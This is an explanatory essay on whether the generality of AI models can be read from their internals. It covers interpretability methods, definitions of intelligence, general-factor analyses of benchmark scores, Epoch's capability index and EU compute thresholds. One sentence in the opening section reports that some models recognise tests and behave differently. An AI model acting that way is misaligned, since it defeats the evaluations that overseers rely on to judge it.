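# Assessing the Generality and Intelligence of AI Systems from Their Internals

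## What would it mean to read generality off a model's internals?

Developers usually judge an AI model by its behaviour, setting it problems and scoring the answers. A smaller body of research looks for signs of ability inside the model, in the numbers set during training and those the model computes while it works. Researchers call these numbers, and the mechanisms they implement, the model's internals. It is an open question whether internals can show a model's generality, meaning the breadth of its ability across kinds of task, including kinds unlike those in its training.

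Interest in the question comes largely from the weaknesses of behavioural tests. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of research on model internals, lists several. Test questions leak into training data, and a single copy of a benchmark in the training text can inflate the score. Models reach a benchmark's ceiling long before they have the wider ability its designers cared about. Some models recognise when they are being tested and behave differently. Two models can also give the same answers through different computations, one robust and the other brittle.

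### Inside a language model

A neural network is a long calculation containing adjustable numbers called weights, or parameters. Training changes the weights in small steps, over many examples, to reduce the error in the output, and afterwards they normally stay fixed. Activations are the intermediate results of the calculation, and they change with the input. The calculation runs in stages called layers, and each layer works on the activations from the layer before.

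Most current language models use a design called the transformer. Text enters as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the model turns each token into a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. Write $h_0$ for these starting vectors. Leaving out some rescaling steps, layer $\ell$ then computes

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

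The attention step, Attn, moves information between positions in the text. It has several attention heads that work in parallel. For each position, a head scores how well the vector there matches the vectors at earlier positions, converts the scores into proportions that sum to one, and adds up transformed versions of those vectors, weighted by these proportions. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) step treats each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to every entry, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Both steps add their output to a running total called the residual stream.

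After the last layer, one more matrix converts the vector at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary. A standard formula turns these scores into probabilities. The software then picks a token, appends it to the text, and runs the calculation again. A paragraph of output takes a hundred or more runs.

In one sense, a model's generality is in its weights, because the weights determine what the model computes for any input. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and see what it does. Researchers want to learn more from the internals than they can by running the model, either through a faster way to assess generality or through an assessment that covers tasks nobody thought to test.

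### Three kinds of evidence

The easiest evidence to collect comes from the weights alone. A researcher computes a statistic of the weight matrices, such as how many directions they effectively use, without running any text through the model. The result therefore does not depend on the choice of prompts, but it also has no direct connection to any task.

Studying activations again involves tasks, because the researcher must choose which inputs to run. The researcher records the resulting activations and looks for structure in them, often with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property from the activations. Barez and colleagues stress that a successful probe proves little by itself, because the model may not use the information the probe decodes.

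To find out whether the model uses it, researchers intervene. They switch off an attention head, or overwrite an activation with one from a different input, and observe what happens to the output. This is practical because the residual stream is a sum, so they can remove or replace one component's contribution and leave the other terms in place. Interventions support causal claims, but they take the most computing and researchers' time. They can also mislead, because other components sometimes compensate for a missing one, so an unchanged output does not prove that the component had no role. Much of the detailed work has used small models, often GPT-2 Small, which has about 117 million parameters.

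### Rival meanings of generality and intelligence

None of this evidence bears on generality until somebody says what generality is. The most ambitious definition comes from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007) they boiled down some 70 existing definitions to one sentence, that intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and then turned the sentence into a formula:

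$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}.$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent, $E$ is the set of all computable environments, $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the agent's expected total reward in environment $\mu$, and $K(\mu)$ is the length of the shortest program that generates that environment. Each extra bit of program length halves an environment's weight in the sum, so simple environments count most.

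Nobody can compute $K$ exactly, so *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) treats the formula as a theoretical definition, unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) points out that the formula still yields a measure with a smaller set $E$. A smaller set makes the measure usable, but the result then depends on the choice of set.

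A second family of definitions is about learning. In 2019 François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzle benchmark, defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it started with and how much experience it has had. By this definition, a system that has practised everything may perform superbly and still rate low. Pei Wang's definition, which *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) discusses alongside Legg and Hutter's, also stresses adaptation, with insufficient knowledge and resources. In *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter also want an agent that can learn and adapt, but as a means to performing well across environments, and their formula adds up performance.

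In the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the page *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?* advises readers to assess generality by how much a system learns, not how much it knows. It treats generality as a matter of degree. The chess program Deep Blue could not even play checkers, whereas the algorithms behind the Go program AlphaGo also mastered chess and Atari video games. The page acknowledges that no mature formal theory of generality exists.

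In the AlphaGo case, the training algorithm carried over from Go to chess, but each game needed a newly trained network with its own weights. If generality is the ability to learn, part of it may therefore lie in the training procedure, and inspecting a finished network would not reveal that part. Language models are a partial exception, since they can learn a new task from examples in the prompt while their weights stay fixed.

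The supplement's example of two people learning their way around shows how much the choice of definition matters. Alice memorises the turns to each place she needs, and Beth studies a map. In a version with invented numbers, Alice has memorised 300 trips across three towns where she has lived, while Beth knows only one of those towns and can manage 100 of the trips. Alice ranks higher by the number of tasks each can perform. Both then move to a fourth town, get an afternoon to prepare, and are asked to make 100 trips picked at random. Alice has memorised perhaps ten routes, while Beth can get nearly everywhere with a map, so Beth ranks higher on learning efficiency. Legg and Hutter's sum could favour either of them, depending on whether $E$ contains unfamiliar towns and how much weight those towns get.

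If we tested Alice only on her usual errands, we couldn't tell whether she had a list of routes or a map in her head. Someone who could look inside her head would see the difference at once. Researchers hope to do the same for AI systems with internal measures.

### A proposal to drop "intelligence"

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, think that the word "intelligence" does more harm than good in evaluation. In their plots a model with a higher ARC score is not necessarily the one that people prefer on LMArena, a site where users vote on answers, and neither ranking carries over reliably to question answering, extraction or coding. They propose to evaluate generality instead, and they define it as expected performance over a distribution $Q$ of tasks:

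$$E_G(M) = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim Q}\,[f_M(t)],$$

where $f_M(t)$ is model $M$'s score on task $t$, between 0 and 1. The definition does without two assumptions that they find in much current testing: that some fixed set of tasks is the right one (they call this stability), and that a hidden quantity called intelligence produces the scores (realism).

An average can leave out how a model's successes are spread across difficulties, so they add a second quantity, $\Gamma_M = 1/S_M$, from earlier work by José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues. The spread is $S_M = \sqrt{\int (h - \mu_M)^2\,\psi_M(h)\,dh}$, where $\psi_M(h)$ is the model's success rate on tasks of difficulty $h$, $\mu_M$ is the mean difficulty of its successes, and the integral covers all difficulties.

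$\Gamma_M$ has been called a direct measure of generality, because a model with a small spread succeeds on easy tasks and fails on harder ones, with no gaps or isolated successes. But if one system solves everything up to difficulty 1 and nothing harder, and another does the same up to difficulty 10, their spreads are about 0.29 and 9.1, so the weaker system counts as about thirty times more general. $\Gamma_M$ is a useful measure of evenness, but it does not measure strength. A claim that some internal quantity tracks "generality" therefore has to specify whether it means evenness or strength.

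The attack on realism matters more for internals, because looking for generality inside a model assumes that breadth leaves some trace there. The strongest version of this assumption is that the model contains a single hidden variable akin to the general factor, the one statistical dimension that best summarises scores on many tests. Dhar and colleagues argue against such a variable with a story about three engineers who build robots for handball, badminton and polo. One of them postulates an "athletic intelligence" vector and fails, because no finite vector can meet the conflicting demands of the three games. But Dhar and colleagues stipulate this failure, so only experiments can decide whether trained models share mechanisms across tasks.

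### Does it matter how the work gets done?

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply to every possible conversation up to some length. It would pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell machine from human by conversation alone, but it only looks up its replies. Most people feel that such a machine is not intelligent, which suggests that intelligence depends on a system's inner workings, not just its performance.

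*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) calculates the size of the lookup table in Block's machine. For conversations of 100 words over a vocabulary of 10,000, the table needs $10^{400}$ entries of roughly 1,300 bits each, or about $10^{403}$ bits. The observable universe has about $10^{80}$ atoms. Choi defines a system's "intelligence density" as the logarithm of the number of independent outputs it can produce, divided by the length of its full description. Block's machine has a density of about $10^{-400}$. A short multiplication program can produce more outputs as the numbers get longer, while its description stays the same length, so its density grows without limit.

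Grzankowski (2024), in *Real sparks of artificial intelligence and the importance of inner interpretability*, applies the argument to language models. He criticizes the 2023 study in which Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft credited GPT-4 with "sparks" of general intelligence based on its replies to prompts. When a child passes a psychologist's test, he argues, we trust the result because we already know that the child's brain works much like an adult's. We lack that knowledge about a language model, and one trained on much of the internet may be mimicking intelligence. Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do sums, was similarly picking up cues from the people around him.

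Grzankowski wants to find an internal state that represents something and shapes the output because of what it represents, an idea he takes from the philosopher Fred Dretske. In one of his two cases, GPT-2 Small can supply "Mary" as the last word of a sentence in which John and Mary go shopping and John then hands some milk to somebody. Researchers traced this to a set of attention heads that find the names, suppress the one that occurs twice and output the other. Grzankowski calls this a dumb process because it doesn't use grammar or the fact that people rarely hand things to themselves.

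The other case is a small network that researchers trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. They found the state of the board in its activations, and when they altered that state partway through the calculation, the predicted moves changed to suit the altered board. He counts this as a real spark, if the finding holds up.

A behaviourist can reply, in the words of *Universal Intelligence*, that if a system can perform well in a wide range of environments, "that is all that matters". Choi's numbers support this reply. If no lookup table of the required size could exist, a real system that answers arithmetic questions about arbitrary numbers must contain an algorithm, and broad enough behaviour is already evidence of a decent process. The behaviourist can accept Block's machine as a thought experiment and still hold that no such machine will ever exist.

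Trained networks, however, fall somewhere between the table and the algorithm. They are big enough to memorise a great deal, and the tests people give them are finite. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) cites work by Beckmann and Queloz according to which a single language model uses different internal processes for different tasks, and only some of these processes resemble understanding. Grzankowski's method suits such a model well because it judges one process at a time. But it provides no scale of generality, and a process it judges favourably may work only for one board game.

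The two camps do not need to agree here on what intelligence is. Generality includes performance on tasks that nobody has tried yet, so even a strict behaviourist has reason to ask whether a model has stored a list of routes or a map.

### Four tests for an internal measure

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that explaining a model's internals could count as evaluation if the explanations are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. It rates four families of method, and none meets all three standards. Probes do best, clearly passing on reproducibility and getting a "maybe" on the other two, while attention maps fail all three. Measures of generality need similar standards, and four tests seem fair to apply to them.

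A measure of generality should give the same value for networks that compute the same function. The residual stream has no preferred axes, so one can rotate its coordinates and adjust the matrices that read from and write to it without changing what the network computes. A statistic that changes under this rotation partly measures the arbitrary choice of coordinates.

The requirement is harder to state when two networks produce the same outputs in different ways. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar et al., 2025) compares two small networks that draw the same picture of a skull. One came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images by selection, and it organises the drawing around features such as the skull's symmetry. The other came from ordinary training, and its internals are fragmented and disorganised.

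Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, showed that differences of this kind affect how much a network forgets when it is retrained. They took networks that compute $y=|x|$, some built by hand around the symmetry and some trained from scratch, and repeatedly retrained them towards a different slope and back, using only inputs of zero or above. Then they measured the error on negative inputs. The hand-built networks forgot substantially less, and so did Picbreeder networks in a similar experiment with images. These are tiny networks, and the advantage holds only when the new material fits the old organisation. Still, the results show that networks that perform equally well now can differ in how well they learn later. If generality means performance, a measure should give equal scores to networks whose outputs agree on every input. If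 it means learning, the measure may legitimately score such networks differently, and the test applies only to rewrites that also leave later learning unchanged.

A measure of generality should also make accurate predictions about models it was not fitted to, preferably ones from new developers and with new designs. Almost any statistic with a few adjustable constants can correctly rank the twenty models it was tuned on. Lee and colleagues ask for predictions about new inputs, but only for a single model.

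We should also ask what the measure adds to model size and a quick benchmark. Lee and colleagues imagine a translation model whose training data contains no female doctors and no men who aren't doctors. A neuron that responds to "doctor" in that data responds equally to "male", so we can't tell from the data which it represents. Similarly, if a statistic rises with both ability and size across a family of models, we can't tell from those models which of the two it tracks. Barez and colleagues raise a similar point about AI safety, asking whether methods that use no internals would work just as well.

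Finally, interventions should show that the model uses what is measured. If some structure in the activations underlies broad ability, damaging it should lower scores on many different tasks, and by more than equal damage elsewhere does. This is hard to test for a statistic of a whole weight matrix, because almost any edit that changes the statistic also changes much else. Smaller targets are difficult too. Lee and colleagues report that interventions on supposed features often affect several behaviours at once, work on one input but fail on a similar one, and leave several candidate features looking equally responsible for the same effect.

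## How is breadth of ability measured from behaviour?

To check an internal measure, researchers need an independent measure of each model's ability, which for now comes from behaviour. A single benchmark (a fixed set of problems with a rule for scoring the answers) covers one kind of task. To measure broader ability, researchers collect many models' scores on many benchmarks and examine how the scores vary together. They borrow their methods from psychologists, who have analysed human intelligence tests this way for over a century.

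### From a table of scores to a general factor

The scores go into a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Benchmarks differ in their average scores and in how far the scores spread, so the first step is to subtract each column's mean and divide by its standard deviation. Write $z_{ij}$ for the standardised score of model $i$ on benchmark $j$. Over $N$ models, the correlation between benchmarks $j$ and $k$ is

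$$r_{jk} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} z_{ij}\,z_{ik}.$$

A correlation of 1 means the two sets of scores rise and fall in exact proportion. A correlation of 0 means they have no linear relation, and a negative one means models good at one benchmark tend to be bad at the other. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people's scores on quite different mental tests correlate positively, a pattern psychologists call the positive manifold.

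The correlations between $K$ benchmarks form a $K \times K$ matrix $R$ with ones on its diagonal. Principal component analysis finds the weights $v_1, \dots, v_K$, whose squares add up to one, that make the weighted sum $\sum_j v_j z_{ij}$ vary most from model to model. These weights satisfy $Rv = \lambda_1 v$, where $v$ is an eigenvector of $R$ and $\lambda_1$ is the largest eigenvalue, which equals the variance of the weighted sum. The eigenvalues add up to $K$, so this first component accounts for a share $\lambda_1/K$ of the variance in the table.

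Take three benchmarks that all correlate at 0.8:

$$R = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.8 & 0.8 \\ 0.8 & 1 & 0.8 \\ 0.8 & 0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

With equal weights on the three benchmarks, every row of $R$ gives $1 + 0.8 + 0.8 = 2.6$ times the weight, so the first eigenvalue is 2.6. A contrast between two benchmarks, with weights in the proportion $(1, -1, 0)$, gives $1 - 0.8 = 0.2$, and a second independent contrast gives the same value. The eigenvalues are therefore 2.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and the first component accounts for $2.6/3$, or 87%, of the variance. In general, if $K$ benchmarks all correlate at a positive $r$, the first component's share of the variance is $(1 + (K-1)r)/K$, which is larger than $r$, so a large first component mostly reflects a high average correlation.

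Factor analysis is a similar method that first sets aside the variance unique to each benchmark, including noise, so its percentages tend to be lower. With either method, researchers call a dimension a general factor when it dominates and all the benchmarks contribute to it with the same sign.

### How strong is the factor in language models?

Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, looked for Spearman's pattern in 591 models from Hugging Face, a public repository, using 12 tests of reading, knowledge, mathematics and reasoning. All the correlations between tests were positive, with an average of 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 in human samples. The general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance, whereas it usually accounts for 40 to 50% in humans. Principal component analysis would have given a higher figure, because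 with 12 tests and an average correlation of 0.73, the first component must account for at least $(1 + 11 \times 0.73)/12$, or about 75%, of the variance.

Part of the gap between models and people probably comes from the choice of tests. Nine of the 12 come from one benchmark, MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. None of the 12 measures spatial ability, as human test batteries usually do, so Ilić and Gignac declined to call their factor artificial general intelligence. They had also expected to find four narrower abilities beneath the general one, as a standard theory of human intelligence would suggest. That analysis failed, and they settled on a general factor plus one smaller factor for knowledge and reading. Scores on the general factor correlated at 0.54 with the number of parameters and rose most steeply below about 10 billion parameters.

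Results vary somewhat with the choice of models and tests. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes a 2023 analysis of 29 models that found several correlated factors, including comprehension and reasoning, which correlated at 0.51. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used 156 models and 10 popular benchmarks and found a single factor that explained 75% of the variance. It treats this result partly as a criticism of the benchmarks, since ten tests whose scores rise and fall together may be measuring much the same thing.

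The factor is useful for prediction, whatever it turns out to be. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, took 77 base models (models without later training to follow instructions) and eight benchmarks. The first component held nearly 80% of the variance and the first three about 97%. They then treated a model's position on these few components, $S_m$, as a common currency between training compute and harder tasks:

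$$S_m \approx \theta_f \log C_m + \nu_f, \qquad \log\frac{E_m}{1-E_m} \approx \beta^{\top} S_m + \alpha.$$

Here $C_m$ is the computation used to train model $m$, and $E_m$ is its error rate on the harder task. The constants $\theta_f$ and $\nu_f$ differ between model families, because some developers get more ability from the same computation, while $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the same for all families. Ruan and his co-authors used the second equation to predict how well GPT-4 would do as an agent, acting over many steps, from the results of models weaker than GPT-3.5. Scores on simple question-and-answer tests thus helped predict performance on a rather different kind of work. But GPT-4 dates from 2023, and the same equation may not hold for the models of 2026.

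### Has the factor weakened?

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, tracked the factor over time. His table covers 39 models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to the leading models of late 2025, and 14 benchmarks, but more than half of its cells are empty. Only 19 models have scores on all five of his core benchmarks: MMLU, GSM8K (school arithmetic word problems), MATH (competition problems), HumanEval (short programming tasks) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science). For those 19, the first component accounts for 90% of the variance. Without GPQA Diamond, 22 models have complete scores, and he divides these into four periods.

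| Period | Models | Average correlation | Variance on first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

Krakauer attributes the fall from 92% to 64% to specialisation by the laboratories, which made abilities less closely correlated. On this account, all the laboratories began the second period with the same approach, training larger models on more data. Some then built models that reason at length before answering, and others concentrated on code or tools.

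The last figure is weak evidence because it is based on only four models. With so few models, the first component would, on average, account for more than half of the variance even if the four tests were unrelated. Krakauer calls the result descriptive and excludes that period from his significance tests. His better evidence is a drop from 92% to 77% between the second and third periods, each of which includes seven models and all five benchmarks. The first component is larger than expected by chance in both periods, but the tests do not show that the drop itself is.

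Correlations between benchmarks can also fall because models have become closer in overall ability, even if none has become more specialised. Suppose that overall ability contributes 9 units of variance to each benchmark and that something specific to the benchmark contributes 1. Any two benchmarks then correlate at 9/10. If the next crop of models differs less in overall ability, so that it contributes only 3 units, the correlation falls to 3/4. Krakauer's average scores rose from 59% to 80% between these two periods, and models near the top of a test have less room to differ. Distinguishing this effect from specialisation would take a larger set of recent models, on tests that they have not nearly mastered.

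### A single scale from many benchmarks

Principal component analysis works best when every model has a score on every benchmark, but researchers don't run old models such as GPT-2 on this year's benchmarks. The research organisation Epoch AI works around these missing scores with its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The idea comes from educational testing, where examiners have to compare pupils who sat different papers. If some models have taken both an old benchmark and a new one, their results show how much harder the new one is. A chain of such overlaps makes it possible to compare models that have no benchmark in common.

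As Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets out, the expected score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ is

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}.$$

$C_m$ is now the model's capability, its ECI value, and $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty. The slope $\alpha_b$ controls how sharply scores rise as capability passes difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Epoch estimates all three sets of numbers at once from the scores, without using release dates or training compute, and reports a range of plausible values for each model. The formula does not determine the scale's zero point or unit, so Epoch fixes them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

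In Epoch's example, the benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model with an ability of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, while a model at 150 should score 59% and 72%. Because its slope is steeper, ARC-AGI separates models well when their ability is near 145.4 but poorly when it is far from that. WeirdML separates models less sharply, but over a wider range of ability.

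GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023, which according to Epoch AI is longer than any model since. Its score is about 126. In September 2026, Epoch gave OpenAI's flagship, GPT-6 Astra, a score of 167. By the formula, a model with that score should get about 85% on WeirdML and 99% on ARC-AGI.

The ECI assumes a single dimension, so it cannot be evidence that there is one. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) introduced the method, which places model capabilities and benchmark difficulties on one numerical scale. Two models with the same ECI can have quite different profiles, with one stronger in mathematics and the other in programming, and Epoch publishes separate indices for those two fields. The ECI therefore measures strength rather than evenness.

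### One faculty or many overlapping skills?

Spearman attributed the positive manifold to a single underlying ability, which he called $g$, that every test draws on to some degree. Godfrey Thomson objected in 1916 that tests drawing on overlapping sets of many small abilities would produce the same correlations. Both explanations can fit the same table of scores, as a small calculation shows.

Suppose there are 100 unrelated skills, and each model has a 50% chance of having each one, independently of the others. Three tests each draw on 80 of the skills, and any two tests share 64. A model's score on a test is the number of relevant skills it has. The correlation between any two tests is then $64/80 = 0.8$. This gives the same correlation matrix as the worked example, and the first component accounts for 87% of the variance, although nothing in the set-up resembles a general ability. The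 matrix would also be the same if one general ability supplied 80% of the variance in every test and the rest were specific to each test.

The two cases differ inside the model. In Thomson's, removing one skill slightly lowers the model's scores on the tests that use that skill and does not change its other scores. In Spearman's, damaging the one ability lowers all the scores together. Behavioural scores alone therefore cannot settle whether models contain the single hidden variable that Dhar and colleagues reject.

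Language models can also show a positive manifold for reasons that don't apply to human testing. Their developers train them on overlapping text from the internet. A model that has absorbed more of this text will score higher in both history and medicine, even without a shared method of reasoning. Many public models are also adapted copies of a few originals. Ilić and Gignac cut their sample from 3,862 models to 591 by removing near-duplicates, but their last filter compared names and parameter counts, so relatives with different names could remain. A sample of a hundred variants of a weak model and a hundred of a strong one would produce very high correlations between tests, even though it would effectively contain only two cases.

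Later models are also better at nearly everything, so benchmark scores may correlate because they all rise with release date. Shoe size correlates with vocabulary among schoolchildren of all ages for a similar reason, since both grow with age. Krakauer checked this by fitting a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and analysing only the deviations from it. The time trend accounted for between 47% and 72% of the variance in each benchmark. With the trend removed, the first component still explained 77% of the variance, down from 90%, and all ten correlations stayed positive. Progress over time therefore explains only part of the factor. The correction does not remove other shared causes, such as size and budget, which can differ greatly between models released in the same month.

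Krakauer also looked for structure underneath the factor by subtracting the first component and correlating what was left. Two pairs of benchmarks were then positively correlated, MATH with GPQA Diamond (0.59) and GSM8K with HumanEval (0.53). These pairs may reflect real groupings, which Krakauer calls reasoning and execution. Most of the other correlations were negative, and the average over all ten was −0.24. Most of this negativity follows from the arithmetic. The five benchmarks have almost equal weights in the first component, so after it is subtracted, each model's five remainders must add up to nearly zero. Five equally variable quantities that always add up to zero have an average correlation of exactly −0.25. The negative average is therefore not evidence that models gain one ability at the expense of another, which is how Krakauer interprets the negative values.

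A factor of this kind describes differences between models, so it is undefined for a single model. It also misses whatever the models have in common. If every model in the table scores zero on some task, that column has no variance and drops out of the analysis, however important the task is. The first component could therefore explain 95% of the variance even if every model fails at the same large class of problems.

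### Where the tests run out

Even a single benchmark score depends partly on how the test is run. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports that, in a check by Epoch AI, one model scored from 74% to 80% on GPQA Diamond depending on the settings. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, changing the software that runs the model moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 percentage points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. An internal measure that differs from a benchmark score by five points may therefore be no worse than the benchmark.

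Contamination, when test questions leak into training data, is harder to measure because developers seldom publish that data. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans*, Reddy and Karmakar (2026) searched the web for 513 MMLU questions and found 13.8% of them online with the correct answer. They then had GPT-4o reword 100 other questions to refer to their subjects indirectly. Average accuracy across six models fell by 7.0 percentage points on the reworded questions.

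The web search shows only that a model could have seen the questions. The rewording experiment is weaker evidence than its average suggests. GPT-4o's accuracy did not fall, and indirect wording may simply make a question harder. DeepSeek-R1 scored only 29% on the original questions, where guessing would give 25%, probably because the set-up failed to record its answers properly. The study makes it plausible that MMLU scores are inflated, but it does not establish by how much, and it covers none of the strongest models of 2026.

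Saturation is a bigger problem for measurement, because a benchmark that every leading model has nearly mastered cannot rank them. The ARC-AGI puzzles, in which the solver must infer a rule from a few examples of coloured grids, show how quickly this can happen. Scores on the first version stayed below 20% until 2024. By February 2026, the best system had passed 96%, and the best score on the harder second version was 84.6%, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026). Across the approaches they reviewed, scores typically fell by a factor of two to three from the first version to the second, which Vahdati and colleagues interpret as a basic limit in combining learned rules. Later results from the leading models weaken that interpretation. On the third version, made up of interactive games, the ARC Prize Foundation recorded a best score of 0.5% at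 its release in March 2026 and 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra in September, using its standard harness.

The ECI postpones this problem by adding harder benchmarks, but it still needs tests that a model partly fails. Epoch includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%. A system that scored 99% on everything could not be placed on the scale. We could say that it was above all the benchmarks, but not how far above them.

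METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has the same difficulty with a different scale. It measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half of the time. A model that succeeds at half of the tasks that take people two hours has a horizon of two hours. To measure this, METR needs tasks long enough that the model fails many of them, and such tasks are expensive to create and to time with human experts. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR estimated the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its current tasks cannot reliably measure horizons beyond that.

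People disagree about whether a long horizon on such tasks carries over to ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that tests favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, and that horizons are much shorter in real use, citing figures from inside OpenAI and Google. But employees choose what to hand to a model, so those figures also reflect their habits and their trust in it. Naam's comparison gives good reason to doubt that a model with a 16-hour horizon can do any 16-hour task, but it isn't a controlled measurement that could replace METR's.

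## Are size and training compute good stand-ins for generality?

The simplest internal fact about a model is its number of parameters, which anyone with the weights can count. Researchers also use training compute, the amount of computation used to train the model. The finished weights don't record it, but researchers can estimate it from a few facts about the training run. European law uses both numbers to help decide which models count as general. Both are also baselines that more elaborate internal measures have to beat.

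### Counting the operations

The unit of compute is the floating-point operation, or FLOP. It is one elementary step of arithmetic, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers stored in the computer's version of scientific notation. To process one token, a transformer multiplies each parameter by an activation and adds the product to a running sum, which makes two operations per parameter. In training, a backward pass then works out how each weight should change, and this takes about four more. With $P$ parameters and $D$ training tokens, the total is

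$$C \approx 6PD.$$

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) apply this formula to an unnamed language model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens:

$$6 \times (3.8 \times 10^{9}) \times (3.3 \times 10^{12}) \approx 7.5 \times 10^{22} \text{ FLOP}.$$

The other method estimates compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the running time, the chips' peak speed and the fraction of that speed they reached. An image model in the guidelines took 200,000 chip-hours on chips with a peak speed of $3 \times 10^{14}$ operations a second, running at an assumed 50%, or about $10^{23}$ FLOP in total. The Commission accepts estimates accurate to within 30%, which is a small error for a quantity that varies between models by factors of thousands.

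### How European law uses the numbers

The EU's AI Act of 2024 defines a general-purpose AI model partly as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, but the definition includes no test for this. Recital 98, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, gives the rule of thumb that models with at least a billion parameters should count as significantly general if they were trained on a large amount of data by self-supervision. In self-supervised training, the correct answers come from the data itself, as when a model learns to predict the next token of a text.

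The European Commission's non-binding guidelines turned this into a criterion based on compute. A model is probably general-purpose if its training took more than $10^{23}$ FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. The Commission considers that amount of compute typical for a billion-parameter model trained on a lot of data, and it prefers compute as a measure because it combines model size and data in one number. When the guidelines came out, Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above the threshold and another 126 that might be, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general-purpose AI model or not*.

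The parameter rule and the compute criterion can disagree. The 3.8-billion-parameter model exceeds the one-billion-parameter threshold but falls short of $10^{23}$ FLOP. Another of the Commission's reference models has only 600 million parameters but passes the compute criterion, at $1.3 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, because its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens. The sizes and token counts match those of Microsoft's Phi-3-mini and Alibaba's Qwen3-0.6B. By the developers' own figures, Phi-3-mini scores 69% on MMLU and the base version of Qwen3-0.6B about 53%. If these are the models, ranking them by compute puts the lower-scoring one first.

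Part of the explanation is that data cannot fully make up for a lack of size. A common formula for a language model's prediction error, which Ruan and colleagues quote, is

$$L(P,D) = \frac{a}{P^{\alpha}} + \frac{b}{D^{\beta}} + e,$$

where the other letters are constants fitted to experiments. More data shrinks only the middle term. The 600-million-parameter model saw 60,000 tokens per parameter, against about 870 for the larger one, so by this formula most of its remaining avoidable error probably comes from its size. Data quality matters too. Microsoft trained Phi-3-mini on heavily filtered web pages and on text written by other models.

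Compute also doesn't measure how varied the training was. In the European Commission's examples, a model trained with $10^{24}$ FLOP only to transcribe speech or to play chess is not general-purpose. Under the guidelines, a model below the compute threshold can also count as general-purpose if it can competently do many different things. Whether a disputed model is general-purpose therefore depends on its behaviour.

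The Act uses a higher threshold, $10^{25}$ FLOP, to judge how strong a model is. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more compute than this has "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law then classes the model as posing systemic risk, and its provider has further duties, such as evaluating the model and reporting serious incidents. Providers can contest the presumption with other evidence, including benchmark results, but they bear the burden of proof. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

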